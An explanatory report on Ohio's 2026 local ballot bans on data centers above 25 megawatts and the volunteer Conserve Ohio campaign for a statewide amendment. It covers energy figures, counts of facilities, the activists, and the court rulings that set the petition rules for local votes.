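# Ohio's local votes on data center bans and the campaign for a statewide ban

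## What happened in Ohio, and what counts as a large data center?

On November 3, 2026, ten Ohio communities voted on bans on large data centers, the buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). All ten passed, according to The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026). In all, Ohioans voted on 21 data center measures in 18 communities that day and went against data centers on every one, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) profiles the activists who helped bring about the ten votes and now want a statewide ban. Their volunteer campaign, Conserve Ohio, is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would forbid new data centers above 25 megawatts. The campaign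 fell far short of the signatures it needed for 2026 and now aims for the fall 2027 ballot, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026).

Most of the local bans use the same 25-megawatt threshold. They could stop a handful of giant projects or nearly everything developers now want to build, depending on how that threshold compares with the amount of electricity new data centers use.

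### What a data center does

The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents residential utility customers, describes a data center in its *Quick Facts* as a large building filled with computer servers and related equipment. The servers store, process and move information for streaming video, apps, websites, online business and AI. They run around the clock and give off heat, so the building needs cooling, which uses more electricity and often water.

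AI has raised the demand for very large data centers. Developers train a model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and every answer the model then produces takes more computing. The Congressional Research Service, which Ballotpedia cites in *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, names AI in particular as a driver of data center construction. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12% by 2028, according to Department of Energy figures in Axios' *Inside Central Ohio's data center boom* (2025). The Consumers' Counsel gives a lower forecast, 9% by 2030.

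People often call the biggest facilities "hyperscale" data centers, but the term has no agreed cut-off. Ballotpedia applies it to any large, warehouse-sized facility. The tracking firm Cleanview, in *Data centers in Ohio* (2026), uses it for a campus that serves one of the largest cloud and AI companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. These campuses usually draw hundreds of megawatts. Cleanview does not separate AI campuses from the rest, because most new ones can serve both AI and ordinary cloud computing. A limit on electricity avoids that problem because it applies to a building whatever its computers are doing.

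### How much is 25 megawatts?

A megawatt (MW), equal to one million watts, measures the rate of electricity use at a given moment. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the total a customer uses over time. Household bills use kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

Suppose a data center draws 25 MW without pause for 30 days:

25 MW × 24 hours × 30 days = 18,000 MWh, or 18 million kWh

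Ohio's 5.1 million residential customers bought 52.2 million MWh in 2024, according to federal data in RateWatt's *Ohio Electricity*. That is about 853 kWh per home per month, so 18 million kWh would supply roughly 21,000 homes for a month.

Conserve Ohio's organizers say 25 megawatts could power roughly 25,000 homes, WOWO reported in *Conserve Ohio Pushes Ballot Initiative to Cap Data Centers at 25 Megawatts*. That would be right if each home used 720 kWh a month, a steady draw of one kilowatt. Ohio's utility regulator assumes 750 kWh when it compares bills, and the federal government estimates 900, according to Signal Akron. Those figures give 24,000 and 20,000 homes, so the organizers' number is on the high side but a fair round figure.

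The calculation assumes that the data center draws 25 MW all month. The proposed amendment limits peak load, the highest rate at which a customer draws electricity, so a facility that reaches 25 MW only on its busiest afternoon would use less than 18,000 MWh that month. News reports sometimes give the limit as "25 megawatts a month," which makes a limit on the rate sound like a monthly allowance.

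The limit is low compared with the size of new data centers. On Cleanview's list of the ten largest operating campuses in Ohio, as of mid-November 2026, the largest is Meta's in New Albany, at 637 MW, and the smallest is an Amazon campus at 167 MW, nearly seven times the limit. The ten largest campuses under construction will each have at least 200 MW when complete, and two of them, both Amazon's, will have a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. In July 2025 Meta announced Prometheus, a one-gigawatt campus in New Albany. One gigawatt is enough electricity for 876,000 households, according to Keller, in *Some Ohioans want a constitutional amendment limiting data center development*. All the power plants in Ohio together had a summer capacity of 30,491 MW in 2024, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Ohio Electricity Profile 2024* (2025).

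Projects in small towns are also well above the threshold. In June 2026, a company proposed a 150 MW gas plant outside Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, to supply a single data center customer next door, The Highland County Press reported.

Older data centers are much smaller. *Ohio Data Center Market*, from the industry directory Baxtel, lists 20 facilities in the Cleveland area with a combined 26 MW, and 17 around Cincinnati with 57 MW. All of Cleveland's data centers together are about equal to one 25-megawatt facility. This supports Henry's judgment in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the limit would prevent most modern data centers. It would still allow the kind that businesses and hospitals have used for decades.

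State regulators also used a 25 MW minimum in 2025, when they approved special terms for data centers in the territory of AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. Hall (2026) explained those terms in a legal summary for Ohio State University's farm extension service.

### How many data centers Ohio has

Reports on the November votes ranked Ohio fourth or fifth in the country by number of data centers, with "about 200" or "more than 200." The figures differ mostly because the sources count different things.

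Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* has the most useful breakdown, based on February 2026 data from Data Center Map, an industry database. Ohio had 166 operating data centers, the fourth-highest number of any state. Another 57 were planned or under construction, bringing the total to 223, the sixth-highest. Two months earlier, Signal Cleveland reported 217 data centers from the same database and ranked Ohio fifth. That figure almost certainly includes planned sites too. Signal Ohio, using the same 217, ranked Ohio behind Illinois, which is ahead in Pew's figures only when planned projects are included.

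| Source | Date of count | Number | What it covers | Ohio's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 166 | Operating facilities | 4th |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 223 | Operating and planned facilities | 6th |
| Signal Cleveland | December 2025 | 217 | Facilities in Data Center Map, apparently including planned ones | 5th |
| Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel | Undated | More than 200 | No breakdown | 5th |
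| Cleanview | November 2026 | 82 | Operating buildings | Not ranked |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | 275 | Buildings operating, under construction or planned | Not ranked |

The common figure of more than 200 *operating* data centers in Ohio is therefore probably too high. It appears, for example, in *Ohioans overwhelmingly oppose data centers* (Rogelberg, 2026), whose source is the Consumers' Counsel. The Counsel's fact sheet does not describe them all as operational.

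Cleanview reports far fewer operating sites because it counts buildings, while some directories count facilities, which can be single rooms that companies rent inside a shared building. Cleanview also pays less attention to small sites. Its figures are the better guide to the construction that the bans address. By its count, Ohio had 11 data center buildings online in 2016 and 80 in 2026, with another 53 under construction on 18 campuses and 140 more planned.

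The real-estate firm JLL reported even faster growth in Columbus, an 1,800% increase between 2020 and 2025, according to WOSU's *Energy demands are rising* (2025). WOSU presented this as growth in the number of data centers, but a nineteenfold rise in five years does not fit Cleanview's statewide count of buildings. JLL may have been measuring capacity.

The amount of planned investment is less certain. The Consumers' Counsel wrote that companies plan to invest "up to $40 billion more" by 2030. WOSU traced a $40 billion figure to a study from the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group. *Data centers deliver billions to Ohio's economy, new study finds*, a summary of an industry study, lists "$40 billion+" in private commitments. The sources differ on whether $40 billion is a maximum or a minimum, and it is not clear how much of it companies have already spent, so the figure is best read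 as a rough total of announced plans.

### Where they are, and why developers chose Ohio

More than half of Ohio's data centers are in and around Columbus. In December 2025, Signal Cleveland reported 113 in the Columbus area, 23 around Cleveland and 20 around Cincinnati. The gap is much larger when measured by electricity. Baxtel lists 3,547 MW for Columbus and 83 MW for the other two areas combined. Five of the ten largest operating campuses listed by Cleanview have the suburb of New Albany in their names, and those five account for about 2,000 MW. Axios (2025) found that central Ohio is Amazon's third-largest data center hub in the country, after northern Virginia and Oregon.

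Signal Ohio lists available electricity, flat undeveloped land, and low real estate and labor costs as reasons developers came to Ohio. The Consumers' Counsel adds access to high-voltage transmission lines and closeness to consumers, and the industry study's summary mentions fiber-optic cables for internet traffic. Electricity in Ohio is cheap, but not exceptionally so. Its average price across all customers in 2024 was 11.29 cents per kilowatt-hour, which ranked 28th among the states in the EIA's figures. Developers also benefited from a sales tax exemption on data center companies' computer equipment, which Ohio has offered since at least 2013 but froze for new construction in May 2026, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026).

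A connection to the grid may now be the most important of these attractions. Patrick Scanlon, a developer who tried to rezone 300 acres of farmland in Preble County, near the Indiana border, told Signal Ohio that he chose the site because it is close to power lines that the local utility plans to upgrade. He had no company lined up to use it, but he considered it a good bet because in four years he had never seen a site with both power and zoning stay on the market for more than five days. Local permission to build is a large part of what a developer like Scanlon has to sell, and a local vote can take it away.

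AEP Ohio stopped approving new data center connections in Columbus in March 2023 after concluding that it could not keep up with demand for power, and developers began to look at places such as Lima, Wilmington and Ashville. Development is also shifting to rural areas nationally. Pew found that 87% of operating US data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas and 39% are in counties that have none today. Many of the Ohioans who voted in November live in small cities and villages where people had no reason to think about data centers a few years ago.

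### Moratorium or ban?

A moratorium is different from a ban, though reports on the Ohio votes use the words almost interchangeably. A moratorium temporarily halts approvals or construction. City councils and township trustees usually pass moratoriums themselves, to gain time to write new rules. Findlay's council adopted a 12-month moratorium in April 2026, according to WFIN's *Amendment To Ban Data Centers In Ohio Falls Short Of Signatures*. Cincinnati's council passed one in February and later extended it through the end of the year while the city rewrites its laws, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group. Ohio had about 125 local moratoriums in force before the election, according to Rogelberg.

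Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date. That difference can matter in court, as the village of Lordstown, near Youngstown, found in late 2025. Signal Ohio reported that the village council banned all data centers in response to a proposed $3.6 billion project, then replaced the ban with a temporary moratorium after the developer sued.

The ten measures of November 3 were bans, although Gearino's article calls them "moratorium votes." In Sunbury and Pataskala, for example, voters changed the city charter, a city's basic law, to prohibit large data centers. Such a provision stays in force until voters change the charter again or a court strikes it down.

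The statewide amendment is also a ban. Some of the confusion may come from Conserve Ohio asking for both a ban and a moratorium. After the election, it urged state lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium on all data center development before the end of the year, and it is still collecting signatures for the permanent limit.

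## Who are the activists, and how did the campaign spread?

Conserve Ohio began as a response to two projects in Brown and Adams counties, rural neighbors on the Ohio River east of Cincinnati. In each county, a company that residents could not identify was interested in about 1,000 acres, and officials had signed nondisclosure agreements.

### The land at Mt. Orab

Mt. Orab, a village of 4,300 people in Brown County, has a 1,018-acre industrial "mega-site" on its eastern edge, much of it former farmland. A public agency, the Southwest Ohio Regional Development Authority, sold it to DB STU LLC. According to The Brown County Press' *Mt. Orab residents seek answers on ‘mega-site’*, county records show two purchases dated December 23, 2024, and two more dated January 3, 2025, which together cover about 750 acres. The records list no price for the January purchases because Ohio does not require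 one when a government body takes part in a sale.

The sale became a public dispute a year later. On January 6, 2026, village officials confirmed that they had signed nondisclosure agreements, residents told the Cincinnati television station WCPO. Four days later, residents started a Facebook group, Mt. Orab Residents for Responsible Development.

The council next met on January 20, in a room that holds 33 people. One resident said he was among 80 who stood outside in the cold. A week later, nearly 275 people came to the middle school gymnasium, and one of them asked for a yes or no answer on whether the project was a data center. Brodi Conover, an attorney for the village, answered, "I can't divulge that information," according to WCPO's *Mt. Orab residents pack gymnasium demanding transparency on mysterious 'mega site' project*.

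Eric Lang, a new council member, drew applause when he announced that he had withdrawn from his own agreement. He still could not confirm what the project was, and he doubted that anyone would brief him now.

The local newspaper's editor, Wade Linville, had no more luck when he traced DB STU LLC to Delaware and called its registered agent. Three representatives there would not acknowledge any connection with the company, according to The Brown County Press' *Residents request transparency, voice concerns at Village of Mt. Orab special meeting*. In February, a public records request produced the confidential sale agreement, which gave the buyer's intended use as "a data center and related improvements," as The Brown County Press' *Purchase and sale agreement on Mt. Orab mega site lists data center* reported.

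The agreement did not establish which technology company, if any, was behind the buyer. Some residents suspected Amazon. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* points to Meta instead. DB STU was incorporated on the same day as a confirmed Meta subsidiary in Wisconsin, and the same person's name is on the papers for both. Its Ohio filings also list a second company that appears in the filings of several Meta projects. This evidence is circumstantial, but the overlaps are hard to attribute to chance. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment.

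The Village of Mount Orab (2026) defended the agreements in a public statement on February 17. It called them standard practice that lets a company and a community assess each other before either commits, and it promised to hold any vote on zoning, utility connections or tax incentives in public. Those decisions were still ahead, but the sale had taken place more than a year earlier, and the public agency that made it had signed a contract naming a data center as the purpose.

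### The proposal near Manchester

Adams County residents learned of a project near the river town of Manchester in February 2026, after a television reporter found a request to PJM, the regional grid operator, and asked a county development official about it on air. This account comes from Ben Murray, a researcher with family in Manchester, in Food & Water Watch's *Inside the Fight to Stop a Data Center in Ohio* (2026). Murray works for the group, which campaigns against data centers, but public radio reporters confirmed the main points. According to WVXU's *Adams County residents fear environmental and utility costs of possible data center* (2026), Amazon Web Services was evaluating 1,000 acres in Sprigg Township, and emails between the company and county leaders suggested that the project had been under consideration for years. A utility filing put the project's possible demand at 1,300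 MW, 52 times the limit Conserve Ohio would later propose.

Murray said residents learned Amazon's name only through records requests. He also said Adams County's development director had signed a nondisclosure agreement, as had the elected commissioners of Scioto County, where another data center was under discussion.

Residents won a one-year moratorium in Monroe Township, next to the site. In Sprigg Township, where the site is located, they got only a voluntary pause from the developer. Both townships then voted on zoning in November.

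### The founders

Nikki Gerber, who helped found Conserve Ohio and has become one of its most visible speakers, rents out canoes and kayaks in Adams County and leads guided trips on its waterways. Manchester, in the same county, sits between two power plants that burned coal and oil until 2018. Gerber told WVXU that it took her four years to persuade people that the Ohio River was no longer dirty, partly by jumping into it in front of them. She fears that a data center beside one of the old plants would undo that work. Her livelihood is at stake, as well as the air, water and wildlife she talks about in public.

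Two lawyers drafted the state amendment. Nick Owens, a lifelong Republican who describes himself as a small-town attorney, lives a short drive from the Mt. Orab site. Austin Baurichter practices in Georgetown, also in Brown County. With Baurichter's wife, Karley, and a real estate agent, Jessica Baker, they searched deeds, filed records requests and posted what they found in local Facebook groups, according to Salon's *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers*.

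Owens objects to the noise and pollution, and to the idea that money for schools should make up for them. In NPR's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026), he said he would consider data centers on old industrial sites well away from homes, although the amendment he helped write would ban large ones there too.

Baurichter describes the stakes in broader terms, as a threat to the environment, communities and honest government. Karley Baurichter, a writer who manages the campaign's internal communications, has more personal reasons. She spent childhood holidays on her family's 100 acres in Brown County, and she dislikes AI as an artist. She was in tears when she told Salon that local people use the name Carter's Holler for the site near Manchester, which appears in plans as "Buck Canyon."

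Andrew Gula belongs to the committee that formally represents the petitioners, and he collects signatures at festivals around the state. In interviews he has talked more about politics and tactics than about his own home. He told Matter News' *Local Politics* (2026) that it was "far-fetched" to expect politicians to start listening. He also argued that the petition could work even before a vote, because a developer would hesitate to start a project that might be illegal a year later.

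### How the campaign works

The founders moved from a village dispute to a constitutional amendment within about two months. Salon describes them turning to the amendment after Owens helped Mt. Orab's council pass a six-month moratorium in late March. But according to Hall, the petition had cleared its first state review by March 16, so the two efforts must have overlapped.

Five residents of southwest Ohio filed the petition as Ohio Residents for Responsible Development, a name similar to that of the Mt. Orab Facebook group. Baurichter said at the time that organizers already had maps of people around the state who had offered to help and planned to appoint captains for each county, according to WYSU's *Proposed amendment to ban huge data centers in Ohio*. By July the campaign had more than 1,000 volunteers, with nearly 100 leaders heading teams in 70 counties. By late October it had volunteers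 in nearly all of Ohio's 88 counties.

Many of the later leaders were worried about a local project. Holly Wenzinger, a 27-year-old with a degree in environmental policy, joined after a data center went up in her hometown, Perkins Township, near Lake Erie. She now gives talks around the state. *Ohio politicians welcomed unregulated data centers by the hundreds* (Johanek, 2026) describes one she gave to a standing-room-only crowd at a church in Oxford Township, where trustees later tabled a 250 MW proposal. Jessica Winchell, who leads the petition in Portage County, grew up on a farm there. She told Keller she might see data centers differently if they brought many jobs, but she does not think they do.

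The campaign pays no one to collect signatures, and WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) calls it a "100% volunteer effort." Salon reported that the campaign had raised only "thousands of dollars" by July and spent the money on signs and printing petitions. Volunteers often cover their own costs. Owens said the organizers knew from the start that collecting more than 400,000 valid signatures with volunteers and little money would be very hard.

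Some of the campaign's opponents suspect that outside interests are funding it. In late May a spokesperson for the state Senate's majority caucus wrote that interests that wanted Americans' data stored in "communist China" were targeting data centers. Baurichter answered at a statehouse hearing on June 1 that the organizers were the lawmakers' neighbors, not "radicals backed by foreign interests," according to WYSU's *Water woes, NDAs highlights of latest Ohio data center hearing* (2026). Senator Brian Chavez, a Republican who had asked one witness whether he had been paid to testify, said afterward that he took the witnesses at their word. The campaign's unpaid volunteers and budget for yard signs fit Baurichter's account much better than the spokesperson's.

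### From one moratorium to more than 125

Local moratoriums began before Conserve Ohio existed. Jerome Township, near Columbus, passed the first in September 2025, Signal Ohio reported. Nearby Washington Township followed in December with a 90-day pause, according to the Herald-Star's *Green lights stop signs in Ohio* (2025).

In February 2026, WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* reported that around 18 places had passed or were considering a moratorium. The March figure of about 15 includes only places that had passed one, so the lower figure does not show a decline. The number of places with a moratorium then grew at least eightfold in six months.

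| Date | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 18 | Municipalities that had passed a moratorium or were considering one | WYSU |
| March 2026 | About 15 | Communities that had passed one | WYSU |
| June 1, 2026 | More than 50 | Local governments with a moratorium | WYSU |
| September 18, 2026 | More than 125 | Moratoriums then active | Rogelberg, citing the Ohio Capital Journal |

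The September count leaves out moratoriums that had already ended. Ashville's council, for example, rescinded a 180-day pause it had passed in December 2025, according to mjbommar's online dataset *Ohio Moratoria*. A single moratorium can also cover several communities. The one Butler County's commissioners passed in June applied to the six townships where the county controls zoning, according to WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026), so it would count as one moratorium but six affected communities.

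Facebook helped spread the idea. Jay Kidd, an administrator of Coalition Against Data Centers in South Ohio, told WYSU that members shared their successes and failures there to guide other towns. Murray said he spent days working out how to respond to a wetlands permit in Adams County, then talked Scioto County residents through a similar one in person.

Some communities acted before any developer proposed a data center. South Bloomfield, a village south of Columbus, for example, eliminated all its industrial zoning to keep data centers out. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned in March that companies see a community with a moratorium as an unpredictable place to build, which is the effect a village like South Bloomfield wanted.

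### Who supports it

By nearly every account, support crosses party lines. Gearino describes a cross-section of urban and rural Ohioans from both parties, and Salon found Trump supporters working alongside young socialists. People outside the campaign have noticed this too, not just organizers, who have an obvious reason to stress it. Gene Krebs, a former Republican state lawmaker from Preble County, told Signal Ohio that he had never seen people there "so universally upset" about anything.

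The campaign has not endorsed any candidate for statewide office, which makes it easier for people who vote differently to work together. Linda Moodie, an independent who collected signatures at a Halloween event in the Cincinnati suburb of Fairfield, told NPR that she didn't trust any of the candidates to do the right thing, though she planned to vote for the Democrat Sherrod Brown for US Senate.

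Support is less evenly balanced between city and country. The petition drive began in the countryside, and by July it had signatures from all 88 counties. But in June, only about 5,000 of its nearly 84,000 signatures came from Franklin County, which includes Columbus, the state's largest city, Matter News reported. That is 6% of the total, though the county has more than a tenth of Ohio's people and most of the state's data centers. Some city governments did respond to the issue. Cincinnati, for example, began studying data centers to update its zoning rules, WYSU reported.

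### Who was behind the ten local votes?

Gearino writes that the activists "helped spur" the ten local bans on the November ballot, which fits the evidence better than NPR's report that Conserve Ohio was "behind" them. The campaign supplied a model text and a network of volunteers, but people in each town had to collect the signatures and were often already in a fight of their own.

According to Gula, the idea for local petitions came from volunteers rather than the campaign's leaders. The volunteers could see how long the statewide petition would take, and some asked why they should not protect their own town first. By June, when Conserve Ohio announced that it would miss the deadline for the 2026 ballot, about five local petitions were active. The petitions used wording adapted from the state amendment, which is why most of the local bans have the same 25-megawatt threshold. Gula gave the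 example of Sunbury, north of Columbus, where the council had passed a moratorium on an Amazon project in April but residents wanted something permanent.

Much of the campaign depended on local people, as in Trenton, a small city in Butler County. Trenton's petition used the 25-megawatt limit, but the signatures came from members of a local group, Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, according to *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026). Barry Blankenship led the resistance, and when the city refused to put the measure on the ballot, he took the case to the Ohio Supreme Court and won.

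Piqua, north of Dayton, had a dispute similar to Mt. Orab's. City officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer called J5 LLC, which Hunterbrook Media also linked to Meta. Residents posted a copy on Facebook, and it was almost identical to the Mt. Orab agreement. Opposition in Piqua did not depend on organizers from Brown County, and more than 2,500 people signed an online petition against the project.

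None of the ten bans was in Brown or Adams County, and Mt. Orab was not among the 18 communities that voted on data centers in November. Conserve Ohio was even less involved in the moratoriums. Owens helped with Mt. Orab's, but many other towns passed theirs independently, and the earliest came months before the campaign had a name.

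## How can Ohio residents put a data center ban to a local vote?

Residents' options depend on where the land is and whether officials have already made a decision about it. Residents of a city or village can petition to change its charter. Township residents cannot, and most of them can vote only on zoning. Councils and trustees can also pass a moratorium without a petition or public vote.

| Route | Where | Signatures needed | What it can do |
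|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | Cities and villages with a charter | 10% of votes cast at the last municipal election | Ban data centers until voters change the charter again |
| Proposed ordinance | Cities, villages and some townships | 10% of votes cast for governor | Enact an ordinary local law |
| Referendum | Cities and villages | 35% of votes cast for governor, within 30 days | Cancel one council decision |
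| Zoning referendum | Townships | 35% of votes cast for governor, within 30 days | Cancel one zoning change |
| Vote on a first zoning plan | Townships without zoning | None | Bring in zoning |
| Moratorium | Cities, villages and townships | None, and no public vote | Halt projects for a limited time |

### Changing a city or village charter

Article XVIII of the Ohio Constitution lets any city or village adopt a charter and use it to exercise "all powers of local self-government," as long as its regulations do not conflict with the state's general laws. A council can propose a charter amendment by a two-thirds vote, but only voters can approve one. A later council therefore cannot remove a data center ban from the charter without voters' approval.

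Residents can also propose an amendment by petition. Section 9 of the article requires signatures from 10% of the municipality's "electors," and Section 14 bases that percentage on "the total vote cast at the last preceding general municipal election." Once the petition has enough signatures, the council must put the amendment to voters, and a majority of those voting decides. Under Section 8, the vote takes place at the next regular municipal election if one falls 60 to 120 days after the council passes the necessary ordinance. Otherwise, the council must call a special election within the same period.

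Residents of a place without a charter can still propose an ordinance. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 731.28*, they need signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast there for governor. This is usually more than a threshold based on local elections would require, because more people vote for governor.

### The Trenton case

In January 2026, Trenton's city attorney, Nick Ziepfel, said a public vote on a data center project itself was "highly unlikely" because the decision was administrative, according to the Journal-News' *Could a data center in Trenton be put to a public vote?* Other communities in Butler County had passed moratoriums, but Trenton had not. On July 8, Barry Blankenship and his neighbors filed a petition to ban data centers over 25 MW through the city charter. Blankenship expected the ban to stop only later projects, not the 250 MW facility already under construction half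 a mile from his home, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot*.

The group submitted 464 signatures, and the county elections board found 336 of them valid. The board also certified that 1,277 people had voted in Trenton in November 2025, when the city had 8,197 registered voters. The requirement depended on which of those numbers was the base:

10% of 1,277 votes cast = 127.7, so 128 signatures

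10% of 8,197 registered voters = 819.7, so 820 signatures

Ziepfel presented both readings at a special council meeting on August 3, according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026). The county prosecutor's office, which advised the elections board, thought the lower number was correct. WVXU (2026) reported that the Ohio Secretary of State's petition form also uses votes cast as the base. The council chose the higher number anyway and rejected the petition 4 to 3, according to WCPO.

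Three days later, the residents asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty. Their lawyers were Nick Owens and Austin Baurichter, who had drafted the statewide amendment. The company building the 250 MW data center joined the case on the city's side, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Municipal League, an association of cities and villages, filed briefs supporting the city. On September 1, the court ruled for the residents in *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026).

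The city relied mainly on home rule, the power of cities and villages to govern themselves. Trenton's charter cites section 9 and repeats its 10% requirement but does not mention section 14, so the city argued that it was free to define "electors" as everyone entitled to vote. The court had rejected a similar argument in *State ex rel. Wilen v. Kent* (2015), even though Kent's charter explicitly based the requirement on registered voters. A charter cannot override the state constitution, so Trenton's argument, which relied only on its charter's omission of section 14, could not succeed either.

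The city and its allies also asked the court to overrule the precedent behind *Wilen*, *State ex rel. Huebner v. West Jefferson Village Council*. In 1995, the court found in *Huebner* that sections 9 and 14 contradicted each other and that section 9 prevailed, so petitioners needed signatures from 10% of registered voters. In 1996 it reversed itself, reading section 14 as an explanation of how to calculate the percentage in section 9. The West Jefferson petition had 208 signatures and now needed only 49, which was 10% of the 482 people who had voted in the village's last municipal election.

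The Municipal League objected in *Wilen* that the 1996 reading gives "electors" different meanings in different parts of the constitution. The court replied that section 14 does not redefine the word and that the league's reading would treat the section as if it did not exist, and it gave the same answer in the Trenton case. The other petitions in Article XVIII also require 10% of the electors, so section 14 would apply to almost nothing under the city's definition, although that definition would be the natural one if section 9 stood alone.

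The city also argued that the residents had sued the wrong body, because the county elections board runs elections. The court answered that the residents wanted the council to pass an ordinance, which only the council could do.

All seven justices agreed on the result, but two, Patrick Fischer and Patrick DeWine, joined only the paragraph that applied *Huebner* to Trenton's numbers, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026). The court refused to make the city pay the residents' legal fees. It found that the council had disregarded the law but saw no evidence of a dishonest purpose.

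### How Trenton came to vote on November 3

The residents had asked for a vote on November 3, 2026, but the court sided with the city on the date because Ohio holds regular municipal elections in odd-numbered years and that day's election was a state election. The court instead ordered a special election 60 to 120 days after the council passed its ordinance.

Mayor Ryan Perry said city officials had thought this meant a separate election day. At the September 3 council meeting, a representative of the county prosecutor, Mike Gmoser, gave members a letter saying they still had time to choose November 3. The council then passed an emergency ordinance putting the measure on that day's ballot, according to WCPO's *Trenton passes data center ban to November ballot for voters to decide* (2026). The vote was legally a special election held on the same day as the general election, and voters approved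 the ban.

The council acted just in time. November 3 was 61 days after its meeting, and the deadline for charter amendments was the next day.

Residents of Johnstown, northeast of Columbus, also came close to the deadline. They submitted 180 signatures on September 2, and the elections board validated 133, about ten more than they needed. But the council's clerk said its members could not all meet until September 8, according to The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures*. A county elections official warned that a separate special election would cost the city more, because fewer issues would share the expense. In both Johnstown and Trenton, about a quarter of the signatures were invalid, so a petition with only the minimum number of signatures will probably fall short.

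In nearby Heath, the dispute was over whether petitioners could add signatures after filing. The city had 2,199 voters in its last municipal election, so a petition needed 220 signatures. Margo Mayberry had 276 valid ones, in two batches. The city's law director, David Morrison, refused to accept the second batch, citing a state law against adding to a petition after filing. Owens argued that an Ohio Supreme Court ruling from 2000 allowed Mayberry to withdraw both batches and file them together as a new petition, according to The Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data-center ban on the Nov. 3*. Petitioners in Granville, in the same county, also fell short at first, but they collected more signatures and got their measure onto the ballot.

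Not every council resisted. Sunbury's voted unanimously on July 15 to send its residents' amendment to the ballot, 1808Delaware (2026) reported.

In Sidney, north of Dayton, the city clerk rejected a petition to let voters recall elected officials, an effort Hall connects to the city's data center dispute. The clerk said residents should have filed a certified copy of their proposal before collecting signatures. The Supreme Court ruled on September 3 that this requirement applies to proposed ordinances and referendums, and to charter amendments only if a city's charter adopts it, according to Court News Ohio's *Sidney Must Submit City Recall Election Proposal to Board of Elections* (2026). Cities whose charters don't adopt the requirement therefore can't use it to reject a charter petition for a data center ban.

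### Reversing a council's decision

A referendum lets residents reject a decision a council has made, such as a rezoning. It can stop a particular project early, because the decision does not take effect unless voters approve it. But residents have only 30 days to file, and they need far more signatures than for a charter amendment. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 731.29 Petition for referendum* (2025) requires signatures equal to 35% of the votes cast for governor in the municipality, up from 10% in *Section 731.29 Petition for referendum* (2010). State lawmakers raised the requirement through House Bill 96, the 2025 state budget.

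Residents cannot force a referendum on an emergency measure, which takes effect immediately, or on an administrative act, which applies existing law instead of making new law. Both limits were at issue in the other data center case, which the Supreme Court decided on August 7, less than a month before it decided Trenton's.

That case came from Ashville, a village south of Columbus. On April 6 its council voted 5 to 1 for a resolution approving preliminary terms with EdgeConneX, a developer that wanted to build two data center buildings and an 800 MW gas plant. Brian Meyers, one of the residents who later sued, learned of the project from an announcement on the back of his water bill, according to The Marietta Times (2026). The council declared an emergency, partly "so that this project is not unnecessarily delayed." Residents collected enough valid signatures for a referendum, 669 in all.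 The village's fiscal officer, April Grube, refused to certify the petition on the grounds that the resolution was both an emergency measure and an administrative act.

In *State ex rel. McNamara-Smith v. Grube* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio ordered Grube to certify the petition. State law requires a council to give its reasons for an emergency in the measure. Ashville's resolution repeated the law's phrase about public peace, health and safety. It also mentioned delay, but the court said that reference could apply to almost any emergency measure. The resolution did not explain why waiting the usual 30 days would hold up the project.

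The court left the county elections board to decide whether the resolution was administrative, saying the question was not Grube's to answer. Justice Jennifer Brunner wanted the court to take up the question on an expedited schedule. The board later voted unanimously to allow the referendum, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

The ruling protects residents less than it might seem to, because courts can check whether a council gave a specific reason for an emergency, but not whether the reason was a good one. In an earlier case, the court accepted an emergency clause that mentioned how late it was in the construction season. A council that wrote its emergency clause more carefully than Ashville's did could probably still block a referendum on a data center deal.

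### Voting in a township

Township residents have fewer options. They cannot put a ban in a charter under Article XVIII, which applies only to cities and villages. They also generally lack petition rights, except in townships that have adopted "limited home rule," a form of government with broader powers. Residents there can propose resolutions and force referendums much as city residents can, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 504.14 Filing initiative and referendum petitions* (2025).

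Elsewhere, township votes are about zoning, the rules on how owners may use their land. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 519.11 Zoning plan to be submitted to electors* (2010) requires trustees who adopt a township's first zoning plan to put it on the ballot, and the plan takes effect only if a majority approves. Only people in the area the plan covers can vote, which excludes residents of cities and villages inside the township. The vote can matter a great deal for a data center because a township without zoning can't block one by refusing to rezone the land.

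Once zoning is in place, residents can seek a referendum on a change to it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 519.12 Zoning amendments* (2026) gives them 30 days to collect signatures equal to 35% of the area's votes for governor and requires them to attach a map of the affected land. House Bill 96 also raised this signature requirement, from 15%, despite the Ohio Township Association's opposition, according to the association's *House Bill 96 (State Operating Budget)*.

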